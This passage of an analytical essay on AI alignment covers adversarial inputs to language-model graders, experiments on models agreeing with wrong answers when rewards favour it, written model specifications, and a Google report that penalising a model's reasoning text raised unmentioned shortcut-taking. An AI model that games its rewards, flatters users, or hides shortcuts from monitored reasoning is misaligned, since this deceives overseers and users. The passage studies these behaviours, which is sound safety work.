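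Dai had also remarked that networks rely too much on fine detail. Someone disputed this, saying that the problem fades with scale, citing the shape bias of very large vision models, and that artificial and human vision become more alike as models grow. Dai asked whether scale was the cause or whether designers had been aiming for a higher shape bias. The newer test by Kim and colleagues partly supports this reply, but the reply does not answer the main objection, because a model with a human-like preference for shape still needs someone to say which situations are good.

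Salvatore and colleagues see adversarial examples as a warm-up problem for aligning AI systems with human values. They warn that making a system behave well on all possible pictures and texts may be even harder than making vision robust.

### What language changes

The comparison with image classifiers is weakest for language models. In Mądry's example, a classifier starts with meaningless class names like "tap" and "toc". A language model has read people use "honest", "fair" and "cruel" in a huge number of contexts. Its data therefore already contain human concepts, whether or not those concepts are natural abstractions that any learner would find.

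Learning from data has weakened an older worry that a specification would leave out something essential. Davis cites Katja Grace's observation that image generators have no trouble producing realistic faces. They include details such as nostrils, which a programmer writing rules for faces might forget. Language models also put English adjectives in the usual order without anyone programming the rule.

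But a model can learn a concept without using it to choose what to do. A model that has read human writing has probably learned both what is true and what people tend to believe, and training on people's ratings can reward either. Its grasp of a concept may also fail on unusual text. Salvatore and colleagues think that for any given next word, there are probably vast numbers of gibberish sequences that would lead a language model to produce it. They cite work by Yamamura and Ganguli, who used adversarial text to raise the grades that language models gave to answers. This matters for training because developers often use language models to rate other models' answers.

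Language also lets people tell a model what they want, which nobody can do with an ordinary image classifier. Harris and colleagues tested a version of this in which the training rewards were flawed but the prompt described the flaw. A model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right. When the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and a reward of $s$ for agreeing, with $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5. If the values of $s$ were spread evenly, agreeing with a wrong answer paid exactly as much on average as correcting it. Some models also got a description of how easily the evaluator could be swayed. In the final test, the description was of an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, which none of the models had met in training:

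| Training | False-positive rate (calling a wrong answer right) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages in the last row combine six training runs that learned to follow the description with three that kept agreeing with wrong answers. The runs differed only in their random seed, so the task was underspecified even with the descriptions.

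In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on political articles written from four partisan viewpoints, with the viewpoint named in each prompt, and then asked it for unbiased writing. It was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without the labels. The original model, before any of this training, scored 82.0%. Naming the bias therefore undid a little under half of the damage. (A language model did the grading, and a related model had written the training articles, so the figures are rough.)

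Both tasks are small and depend on the model already knowing what "unbiased" or "easily swayed" means. They still show that a description in words can change how a model generalises from flawed rewards. This counts against the strong reading of the argument but not the weak one, since the words come from people.

### Written specifications

Leading developers now write long descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its Model Spec a formal framework for model behaviour. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says OpenAI published it because a clear public framework is needed as AI systems become more capable and widely used.

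Documents that specify how AI models should behave have been moving from lists of rules towards explanations. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which it uses in training its Claude models, replaced a list of separate principles with an explanation of why Claude should act in certain ways. It keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

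If the problem is that many rules fit the same examples, it makes sense to give reasons as well. Suppose a model learns from examples to refuse questions about drug doses. The examples do not show whether it should also refuse a nurse who is checking a chart. If the document explains that the concern is harm from overdoses, the model has some basis for treating the nurse differently. The explanation serves the same purpose as the written instructions in learning the prior, except that people write it and a program does not search for it.

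However, a document affects a model's behaviour only through training or through the prompt. If training rewards answers that graders consider faithful to the document, a model that follows the document's reasons and a model that predicts what graders will accept get the same score wherever the graders judge correctly. This is the same tie as the one between the direct translator and the human simulator, and improving the document's wording doesn't break it.

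Anthropic and OpenAI both keep human oversight as a safeguard in case training produces the wrong values. Anthropic's constitution generally puts safety, meaning not undermining appropriate human oversight, ahead of ethics when the two conflict, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. The values OpenAI specifies operate within firm boundaries and under human oversight. Such oversight lets people correct a model whose values differ from the written ones, provided they can see the difference.

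### A penalty on the wrong target

An accident at Google made such a difference harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to safety for one of its leading models. Google reported that in one training run, a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to its written reasoning too, the text it produces while working towards an answer.

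With the penalty, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the penalty by reading the model's reasoning would therefore have thought it a success and overestimated any drop in shortcuts.

The standard training formula makes this unsurprising. A model can lower a penalty on what it writes about shortcuts by taking fewer of them or by writing about them less, and the penalty does not distinguish between the two. The engineers could have stated what they wanted in a sentence. The mistake was in which text the penalty covered, and no wording in a specification would have corrected that.

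Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Some other part of training then has to discourage the shortcuts, but people are more likely to find any that remain described in the reasoning.
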